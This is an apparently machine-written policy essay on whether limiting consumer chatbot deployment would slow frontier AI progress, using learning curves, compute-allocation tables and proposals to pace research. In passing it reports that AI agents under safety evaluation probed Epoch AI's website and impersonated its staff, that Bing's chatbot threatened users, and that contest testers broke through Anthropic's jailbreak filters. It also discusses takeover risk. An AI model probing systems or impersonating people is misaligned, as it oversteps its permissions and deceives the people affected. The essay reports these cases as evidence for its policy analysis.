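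OpenAI's first two years with ChatGPT are a rough test of this view. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of all spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, while Google took 7 per cent. If users' data decided quality, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public ranking based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, reached third place in that ranking within 17 months.

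This evidence is good but has gaps. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and OpenAI's newest model was still first. Some competitors had other sources of data, such as the posts on X in xAI's case, or had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's lead over second place was small. Voters would prefer its model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. Anthropic was also strong in 2026 with far fewer consumers than OpenAI, which supports the same conclusion.

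In the 2024 paper, Korinek and Vipra still thought that user data were not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging company can even benefit from this kind of learning if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. They worried more about a different loop, in which a laboratory with a better model than its competitors can use it to do research faster and so build a still better one. That loop runs on internal deployment, so it would continue even if consumer use were banned completely.

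### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Many economists and lawyers still shared this view in 2025 and 2026, but competition authorities did not fully agree. The American, British and European authorities had raised concerns in a joint July 2024 statement about a few companies controlling the inputs to AI. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, the US Federal Trade Commission was among those who thought companies with large amounts of user data might gain an advantage that nobody could overcome. The centre's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls such concerns "unjustified and overstated".

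Regulators have mostly acted on issues other than data network effects. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, describes proposals focused on partnerships and investments between big technology companies and independent AI developers. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) lists access to data as one risk among several and concludes that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the industry. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe competition between models as strong for now but worry that a few companies could freeze it.

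Radsch (2026) offers the strongest dissent in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, arguing that controlling the sources of future data gives a company more power than owning a lot of data. A popular chatbot would give its owner that kind of control. The theoretical model in Xu (2025), *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, also includes a "data flywheel" that favours the established company.

Radsch could be right about market power even if user data isn't important for frontier progress. A company can use what it knows about its customers to keep them and earn high profits from them, even while a competitor has the better model.

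### How easily people change models

When people switch easily, a lead in data lasts only as long as a lead in the model, because users and their conversations move to whichever model is best. Businesses seem to switch fairly easily, since many already use both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Sacra. Hagiu expects an exception for companies that use a customised model. The model improves as their staff use it, and they lose those improvements if they change supplier.

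There is little public data on how often consumers change chatbots, so search engines are again the best guide. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people, nearly all of them Google users, and required some of the Google users to choose a search engine. Only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. When the researchers offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent accepted. A third of those who switched kept Bing when later free to choose, often because it was better than they expected. People may stay with a familiar product without knowing how good the alternatives are.

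Chatbot users have more reason than search users to compare services, since chatbots' answers differ more visibly than lists of links. But monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to two services, as Korinek and Vipra point out. Emarketer forecast that ChatGPT's audience would be nearly seven times Claude's in 2026, although the two companies' models were close in ability. This suggests that habit and name recognition keep many consumers from switching, so the best model doesn't necessarily get the most consumer data.

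A temporary restriction could have lasting effects on the companies it covers because users form habits. Allcott and colleagues paid another group $10 to make Bing their default for just two days. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using it. Some preferred it, but slightly more had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. If a country suspended its own chatbots for a month and left foreign ones available, many people might never return. The companies would lose data and subscriptions for much longer than the rule lasted.

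### Common requests and rare ones

The search studies suggest that the value of more users depends on what they ask. Suppose a developer needs 100 examples of a request to handle it well, and one conversation in a million contains that request. A service with a billion conversations a day would collect them in about two and a half hours, or five hours if it lost half its users. A service with a million a day would need 100 days, or 200 if it lost half its users. If the request appeared only once in a billion conversations, the large service would need 100 or 200 days, and the small one would need centuries.

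Developers never run out of rare requests, which may be why Bing's quality was still rising on a logarithmic curve. But language models should need fewer examples than search engines do. A search engine learns which page answers a query largely from users' clicks, so it has little data on a query nobody has typed before. A language model can often answer a question it has never seen, because it has learned from a huge amount of text on related subjects. The share of searches for which Cliqz had too little data, 74 per cent, therefore probably overstates the problem for chatbots.

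The effect of losing users also depends on which users leave. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) simulated several prediction programs that each learned only from the users who chose them. Small early differences grew until each program was good at serving one group but worse for the population as a whole. A developer's models could specialize in the same way if it lost a whole group of users. Without teenage users, they would gradually get worse at what teenagers ask for, but hardly worse at chemistry or programming.

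A limit on foreign users could hurt an American developer more than an age limit that excluded the same number of people. Most people who write to a chatbot in Swahili or Bengali live outside the United States, and there is much less text to learn from in those languages than in English. The developer would struggle to replace their conversations, although paid speakers could supply some of the data. Losing these users would mainly make the product worse in those languages and give an advantage to foreign developers who still had them.

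## Learning by doing and feedback from use

Serving users teaches a developer many things that never become training data. Engineers who serve millions of people find cheaper ways to produce answers, product teams see which features people want, and safety staff discover how a model fails. A country that kept the public from using chatbots would lose some of this experience.

Limiting consumer deployment would probably cause only a small loss of learning from use for the most capable models. Studies of factories suggest that experience makes a product cheaper to produce, though by less than the classic learning curves imply, and that it helps less with inventing the next product. Developers can learn many of the lessons that matter for frontier capability from businesses and their own staff. Public use is hardest to replace for finding rare faults and evidence of harm to vulnerable people.

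### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft factories needed less labour for each plane as they built more of them. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, the hours needed for the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N to the power of −1/3. Economists later found similar curves for many other products. They write the general rule, Wright's law, as

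c = c0 (Q/Q0)^(−b).

Here Q is the total number of units made so far, c is the current unit cost, c0 is the unit cost when the total was Q0, and b measures how steeply unit cost falls as the total grows. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time the total doubles. Wright's b of one-third gives a learning rate of about 21 per cent.

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 0.8. A producer that misses one doubling therefore pays 25 per cent more per unit than it otherwise would (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

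If a law permanently removed consumers who would have made up half of a developer's future use, the developer would eventually miss one doubling of cumulative output. Its past experience would reduce the loss only briefly, because AI use grows so fast. For example, if its cumulative output would have grown tenfold in a year, losing half of the new use would limit that growth to 5.5-fold, and its costs would be 21 per cent higher by the end of that year than they would otherwise have been.

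Under Wright's law, a permanent limit on consumer deployment delays a developer by an amount that grows at first and then stays fixed. The developer's experience keeps doubling as often as before, so its costs keep falling at the old pace, but from a higher level. A smaller research budget, by contrast, puts the developer further behind every year.

### Experience or the passage of time

A learning curve can appear even when nobody learns anything. Suppose a product gets 10 per cent cheaper each year only because its parts do, and total output grows by 39 per cent a year, partly because the price is falling. Total output then doubles about every 25 months, and the cost falls by 20 per cent in that time. A researcher who plotted cost against total output would find a perfect learning curve with a rate of 20 per cent.

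The economist William Nordhaus warned in a 2014 paper on the learning curves used by climate economists that statistical methods often can't separate the effect of experience from improvement that would have happened over time anyway. Output usually grows so steadily that experience and time rise together.

American weapons production surged and then fell during the Second World War, for reasons that had more to do with the fighting than with prices. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses this to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling, as it should if cumulative experience matters.

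The earlier version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* used three sets of data: monthly labour productivity for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles; the unit costs of more than 500 military products; and average contract prices in ten categories. The passage of time explained 33 per cent of the fall in cost in the first set, 60 per cent in the second and 54 per cent in the third. The journal version (2022) also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

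Once Lafond and colleagues allowed for time, the remaining effect of experience implied learning rates of about 14, 4 and 7 per cent, well below Wright's 21 per cent. Even these rates could be too high, because they had no monthly figures on research spending. The effect of experience on contract prices disappeared when they let each category follow its own trend over time, although that estimate was very imprecise.

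### Investment and forgetting

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell sharply. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning from experience. In 2001 Peter Thompson collected better records of the yards' equipment and found that Rapping and others had greatly overestimated the effect of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's result shows that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital.

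Savings from engineers' deliberate work can also look like learning from volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip factories to planned efforts to raise the share of usable chips. If AI companies cut their costs the same way, a company that lost its consumers could still use most of the same methods, such as buying better chips and paying engineers to write faster software. But it would have less reason to, since saving a tenth of a cent per answer is worth $1 million a day at a billion answers a day and $500,000 at half that volume.

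Producers can also forget. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner found that the company lost roughly 40 per cent of its accumulated experience each year. When production slowed in the 1970s, the labour needed for each plane rose again. But Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) found that the Liberty yards forgot far less than earlier studies had reported, and possibly nothing.

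Forgetting matters for a temporary ban because a company that forgets quickly will be less capable when the ban ends than when it began. AI companies will probably forget more slowly than Lockheed did. A manufacturer loses much of a riveter's skill when the riveter leaves, but an AI company keeps its improvements to the software that runs its models. Its knowledge of a particular model's quirks loses value sooner, because it replaces its models every few months.

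### Lessons that rivals share

Chipmakers learn largely by reducing waste. Early in a memory chip's production run, up to 90 per cent of output can be defective, and with experience the figure can fall below 10 per cent. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average learning rate of 20 per cent across seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one.

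A company can still learn a lot from its competitors, because together they make far more chips than it does. Suppose it makes a tenth of the world's output, and each competitor's chip adds a third as much to its experience as one of its own. Its effective experience is then 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 3, or 0.4 of the world total, and three-quarters of that comes from others. If it loses half its own output, its experience falls to 0.35 and its costs rise by about 4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if it could learn only from its own production.

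Irwin and Klenow also found that lessons passed between companies in different countries as easily as between companies in the same one. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues also find large spillovers across borders in the chip industry, but stress that companies share knowledge deliberately and could stop. AI developers learn from each other through research papers, open models and staff who change employer. A limit on deployment in one country would therefore reduce its developers' learning by less than their lost output suggests, and developers abroad would have a little less to learn from.

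Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped in making the next in only two of the seven generations they studied, and even there the gains were barely detectable. This weakens the idea that a country must sell a great deal of today's model to be good at making tomorrow's. Lessons from deploying AI probably carry over better, because the same serving software can run many models.

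### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen much faster than any of the factory learning curves. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures the fall since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

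Experience from serving users can't explain all of this. At a chip factory's learning rate of 20 per cent, a 13-fold fall takes between 11 and 12 doublings, so cumulative use would have to grow almost 3,000-fold in a year. Google reported in May 2025 that it was processing about 50 times as many tokens a month as a year earlier, which was unusually fast growth. That is between five and six doublings, enough for a fall of about 3.5-fold at the same learning rate.

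Cheaper chips explain some of the rest of the fall in AI prices. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of compute falls by roughly a third each year, about a sixth as fast as the price of AI. Hardware designed for inference may explain more of the fall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the remaining fall probably comes from research that lets small models do what only large ones could do before.

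Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter, compared with 32 per cent two years later. They suggest that the first company can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Wright's law would produce the same pattern, because a new product's cumulative output doubles quickly at first. The pattern therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

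Nils H. Lehr, commenting on the article, objects that investors may be subsidizing prices. Subsidies could explain some of the fall in prices, but OpenAI's revenue still exceeds what it pays to serve its users.

Other measures show prices falling more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the quality-adjusted posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers fell by about 52 per cent a year. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the market more broadly. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. However, Zhu's index depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points, compared with a total yearly fall of 0.73.

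Either pace can be used to convert a loss of experience into a delay. The table shows how far a developer would fall behind its original path if it permanently lost one doubling of output, at the chip industry's learning rate and at each of the three wartime rates.

| Learning rate | Extra cost per unit | Delay if prices fall 13-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 52% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (memory chips) | 25% | 32 days | 112 days |
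| 14% (wartime labour) | 16% | 21 days | 75 days |
| 7% (wartime contract prices) | 8% | 10 days | 37 days |
| 4% (wartime unit costs) | 4% | 5 days | 19 days |

The longest delay is nearly four months, which is serious when the national lead is six to nine months. But these are delays in making a given level of ability cheaper, and the first company to reach a new level doesn't need to do it cheaply. Spillovers would shorten the delays further. However, cheaper inference also makes research cheaper, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks.

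### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, in which a developer releases its models to the public one after another and learns from each release before the next. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a company can't work out in advance everything people will do with AI, so it needs to learn from use and make corrections quickly. He added that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adapt.

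OpenAI's best early evidence for this came from a review it published in March 2022. The lead writer was Miles Brundage, who later that year questioned whether restraint on deployment would slow AI. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but it found other misuse it had not focused on, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

This is a good example of learning from real use, but OpenAI had no consumer chatbot then. It learned these lessons from developers who paid for access through its API. A ban on consumer products would still have let OpenAI learn from those developers. However, some of the misuse came from the developers' own users, and a broad enough ban would have cut off those users too.

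Altman's argument about adaptation does depend on public access, because people can't get used to a product they aren't allowed to try. Many would still encounter AI at work, though. Adaptation is a reason to care about consumer deployment, but a society that adapts well to AI doesn't get better models as a result.

### What the public finds that others miss

Finding rare faults is the strongest reason to want many users. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A thousand testers who each hold 50 conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million conversations. A popular chatbot would have that many within an hour, and a group of large business customers could supply them in days.

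More conversations don't help if they are all alike. According to Geanakoplos, the economist Kenneth Arrow, who built the first formal theory of learning by doing in 1962, concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than by repeating old ones. Search engines' experience with popular queries fits this conclusion.

The public uses chatbots in ways that companies don't anticipate. Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine in several countries before opening it to more people in February 2023. Within days, users who talked to it for hours received declarations of love or threats. Microsoft said that it had not expected people to use the chatbot for social entertainment, and that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Business customers would probably not have found this fault, since few of them have such long conversations with a search engine. Microsoft's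 first fix was to limit conversations to five questions, which did not require improving the model.

Employees and business customers are also unlikely to show a developer how a chatbot affects someone in a mental-health crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians about how the model should reply, but it could learn how often people needed such replies only from real use.

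A developer can have the public test its defenses against deliberate attacks without selling a consumer product. Anthropic built a set of filters to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical weapons and similar dangers. At first, 183 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found one method that defeated it on every question. In February 2025 the company opened an improved version to the public. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels. The comparison is imperfect because the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, which made it harder to break. But it suggests that open contests find weaknesses that invited testers miss. A government that limited consumer products could easily allow such contests.

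### Who else could teach the same lessons

A developer has three main substitutes for the public, and they are good at different things.

| What the developer needs to learn | Business customers | Vetted testers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to serve answers cheaply | Good, if they use the model heavily | Poor | Fair |
| How people misuse a model | Good for spam and fraud | Good for planned attacks | Poor |
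| Which faults are very rare | Fair, at high volume | Poor | Poor |
| How a model affects vulnerable people | Poor | Fair, with specialists | Poor |
| What ordinary people want | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Where a model fails at skilled work | Good | Good | Good |

Testers can find dangerous behaviour that consumers would rarely see. In October 2026, during an outside safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI said the agents reached no private data. This behaviour required tools and a long task, so someone asking a chatbot for recipes would never trigger it. Most serious faults in future models may be of this kind, which would make expert testers more useful and ordinary users less so.

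Developers can learn the widest range of lessons from business customers, but these customers' contracts limit what a developer can see. As more of them keep their prompts on their own servers, Anthropic will depend more on what they choose to report. A company that loses money because of a faulty answer has a strong reason to complain, and its staff can often explain exactly what went wrong.

### Better products and better models

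The main thing developers have learned from the public is what to build. ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI, because neither the model's test scores nor its business customers had shown that millions of people wanted to talk to it. A country without consumer chatbots could miss the next discovery of this kind.

Companies can also make such discoveries by using their products internally. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code before the company released it in February 2025. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's spending on AI coding for its own staff has risen sharply, which gives it more of this experience.

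Products can improve without any rise in peak capability. Jovanovic (1995) distinguishes inventing a process, which comes from research, from improving it, which comes from experience. Improvement can raise productivity several-fold, but the gains on any one process are probably limited, so long-run growth depends on invention. In AI, serving a model more cheaply or giving it a better app is improvement, and a new training method is invention. By this account, limits on deployment would mostly slow improvement, whose gains would probably run out anyway.

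Use shows researchers which problems to work on. A developer may think its model can handle office work until customers try it, but it doesn't need millions of customers to find out. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although those two topped its index of AI capabilities. One research group found a weakness that the index had missed, and a developer with a few hundred business customers would hear of many more.

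Technologies can also improve a great deal before anyone sells them. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee that found rapid progress in several technologies during years without commercial production. Engineers could clearly measure success in those technologies in a laboratory. The same is true of mathematics and programming, but not of everyday advice. Without public use, a country's models would therefore probably fall behind in everyday conversation well before they fell behind in science.

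## Computing capacity: serving customers or doing research

A developer that loses its consumers loses money, data and experience, but it can use some of the chips that served them for research. A chip can't answer a user's question and train a model at the same time, so when chips are scarce, limiting consumer deployment could speed up frontier progress.

Limiting consumer deployment would free computing capacity for research, but the gain would probably be modest and temporary. Halving service to all customers would make research perhaps 5 to 20 per cent faster, and lost revenue could cancel that gain within about a year. Rules on how developers use their own models for research would probably affect frontier progress more than rules on public use.

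### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at busy times, and it blocked some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Meanwhile, OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes these as signs that demand for AI might be growing faster than companies can build data centres.

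More spending can't end such a shortage quickly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, told the magazine that memory chips and gas turbines were scarce too.

Consumers on monthly plans feel the compute shortage most. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times as heavily costs its developer roughly ten times as much, and Heim says $20 subscribers often use more compute than $20 can buy. Companies have preferred to limit this use rather than raise prices. Consumers therefore probably take up a larger share of a developer's chips than of its revenue, so removing them would free more compute per dollar of lost revenue than removing business customers would.

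### How developers divide their chips

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and its own staff, and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it has. The economist Li Gan quotes the statement in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan infers that Anthropic protects research by selling less compute than customers would buy, and therefore that it values another chip in research more than the revenue the chip would earn.

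Outsiders can estimate the split only from spending. The OpenAI figures below come from Epoch AI, and the Anthropic figures are limits Gan calculated from the registration statement.

| Developer and period | Customers' share of compute spending | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 31% | about 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most 38% | at least 62% |
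| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 73% |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic's "everything else" includes free users and staff use of Claude, so less than 73 per cent may have gone to research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that training took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were more than three times its sales for all of 2025, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers seems to have fallen. A developer can therefore expand its sales and research together, as long as it can buy more chips and earn more from each one.

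Researchers could use even a small number of chips freed from serving customers. The final training run that produces a released model takes only a small part of research compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used about 12 per cent of research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, excluding its video models.

### Slowing research by serving more customers

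In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed slowing frontier research partly by devoting more compute to customers. Developers would use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Publication would discourage cheating, because a company that did capability research in the safety share would give its discoveries to competitors.

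The group would also bar developers from training on customers' data and from buying AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could have an outside firm use its model to produce training data, and count this as serving customers.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed on behalf of the same group that developers publish audited accounts of their compute and then shift compute away from capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* gives an example of such a shift.

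| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These shares are a hypothetical example of what a company might disclose. They leave out a percentage point or two for customers' conversations that the company later trains on.

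Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress as AI takes over the work of improving AI. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to agree on longer-lasting rules.

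Gan's model offers a rough check. In it, the speed of research rises with research compute to the power 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Total compute doubles every six months. At normal speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work. If research runs at m times its normal speed, the same progress takes t months, where

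2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ m.

Cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent of compute makes m the square root of 15/64, or about 0.48. Then t is about 27 months instead of 18, a delay of nine months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, but Gan took the 18-month figure and several other assumptions from the AI Futures Project, so the two results are not independent.

### Halving customer service

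A limit on consumer deployment would move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a developer with Larsen and Dean's first set of shares halves the compute it uses to serve customers. That frees 9.5 per cent of its total compute. If all of it goes to capability research, the research share rises from 64 to 73.5 per cent, an increase of about 15 per cent. With an exponent of 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of √1.15, or about 7 per cent.

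The result depends on the exponent and the starting split. Gan also tests exponents of 0.3 and 1. With a low exponent, extra chips help little, perhaps because researchers have already run their best experiments. With an exponent of 1, research speeds up in proportion to compute.

| Starting point, before halving customer service | Extra research compute | Speed-up, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
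|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's example | 15% | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 18% | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 13% | 22% | 50% |

The Anthropic row counts all compute not used to serve paying customers as research, which is only roughly true. OpenAI could gain the most because it uses the most compute to serve its users, most of whom pay nothing.

Compute grows so fast that a developer would soon have the extra chips anyway. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. At Anthropic's fourfold pace, a 15 per cent increase is about five weeks' growth. Gan's formula gives a similar gain of about three weeks, since with m at 1.07 the 18 months of progress take a little over 17.

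Revenue also pays for future chips, so the gain in research compute may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's compute would have grown fourfold a year, and that halving its service to customers cuts this to three and a half. Its research compute starts 15 per cent higher but falls behind the original path after about a year. If growth drops to threefold, the advantage disappears in under six months. Neither Larsen and Dean's example nor Gan's model includes the effect of customers' payments on the supply of chips.

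A complete ban on consumer sales might free a fifth of the compute a developer uses to serve customers, if consumers use compute in proportion to what Anthropic's subscribers pay. In Larsen and Dean's example, this amounts to 3.8 percentage points of the developer's compute and makes research 3 per cent faster, which adds about 11 days of progress a year. The lower estimate from the drug industry implied that the same loss of sales would slow American developers by a little over half a month a year, so the two effects nearly cancel at first. If consumers use twice as much compute as their payments suggest, the gain rises to about three weeks a year and slightly exceeds the loss.

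A developer barred from serving consumers might not use the freed chips for research. If it has more business customers than it can serve, it could sell them that compute instead, and neither its revenue nor its pace of research would change much. This seems the most likely result at a company like Anthropic, where demand already exceeds capacity, and it would mean that a consumer ban barely slowed or sped up frontier progress.

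### Are research budgets fixed in advance?

Heim has described an internal competition for compute at the leading companies, and has wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that research and serving customers don't trade off so easily, because each research team gets a limited compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. On this view, researchers don't get more chips when fewer people use ChatGPT.

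The objection is probably right over days or weeks. If a government suspended a consumer product for a month, its developer might leave some of the chips idle or lend them to whichever team was ready. Customer use also peaks in the daytime, while training runs around the clock, so some of the freed capacity would be available only at certain hours.

This argument is much weaker against a permanent limit, because a company sets new budgets regularly and would plan the next ones for fewer customers. Teams that always have experiments waiting could also use more chips. The same reader says that research is short of both compute and good ideas, which is a reason to expect a low but nonzero exponent.

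Some chips may be better suited to serving customers than to training models. Anthropic warns investors that it could end up with equipment poorly suited to its needs. But a lot of research now consists of running models, as in reinforcement learning, and chips used to serve customers can do this work too.

Developers can also rent more chips instead of taking them from customers. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top laboratories. If Anthropic lost consumers, it might give up the expensive chips it rents at short notice and continue its research at the same speed.

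### Models that do research for their own developer

Developers increasingly use research chips to run finished models that help build the next ones. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures this by pricing OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the rates outside developers pay. Anthropic estimated, using rough labels, that AI-driven work took about 12 per cent of its compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

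A limit on consumer deployment doesn't restrict a developer's internal use of its models, and may even free up chips for it. The developer may also expect its advantage to come from that internal use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Laboratory staff often have better models than the public. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the models most Anthropic employees could use with those on sale from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 points after accounting for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model from sale. Withdrawing Fable widened the gap, as one would expect if Anthropic kept working with models the public couldn't use.

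### Waiting periods before internal use

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic said it would experiment with a 14-day wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects for the AI Futures Project. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, published a day later, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

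| Waiting period | Delay until AI does all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The results differ mostly because they measure the delay to different milestones, and delays have more time to add up before later milestones. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the modelling is right. Lifland disagrees with Gould and Bostock more about how to judge the results than about the results themselves. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and would like longer ones. Gould and Bostock stress that these waits don't give the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for from pacing.

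The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait. If a new model would make research 10 per cent faster than the previous one, waiting 60 days to use it delays progress by only about five days. If it would double the speed of research, the same wait delays progress by 30 days, and four such models in a row delay it by 120. Waits therefore slow progress most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the AI Futures Project considers progress most dangerous.

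Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the pretraining delay.

Lifland's figures rest on generous assumptions. The calculation starts the 60-to-90-day wait in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are also the middle values of very wide ranges.

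Changing one assumption about AI's judgement can move the dates by more than any of these waits. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures model to separate the skill of judging which small experiments will still work at full scale from the skill of judging whether a better test score means a more useful model. If AI improves quickly at both, as in the original model, the adapted version reaches AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029, 20 months later.

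ronbodkin cites an argument by Tom Reed that, outside coding, most of the data AI needs to reach superintelligence will come only from using models throughout the economy. If Reed is right, keeping models in the laboratory would slow frontier progress more than one would expect from counting chips. But much of that use happens in businesses, which a limit on consumer deployment would not affect.

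annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a government could enforce a wait. The developer files a digital fingerprint of a new model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days, 10 at first and perhaps 90 later, its staff may use the model only for safety testing. They may continue training that same model in the meantime. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

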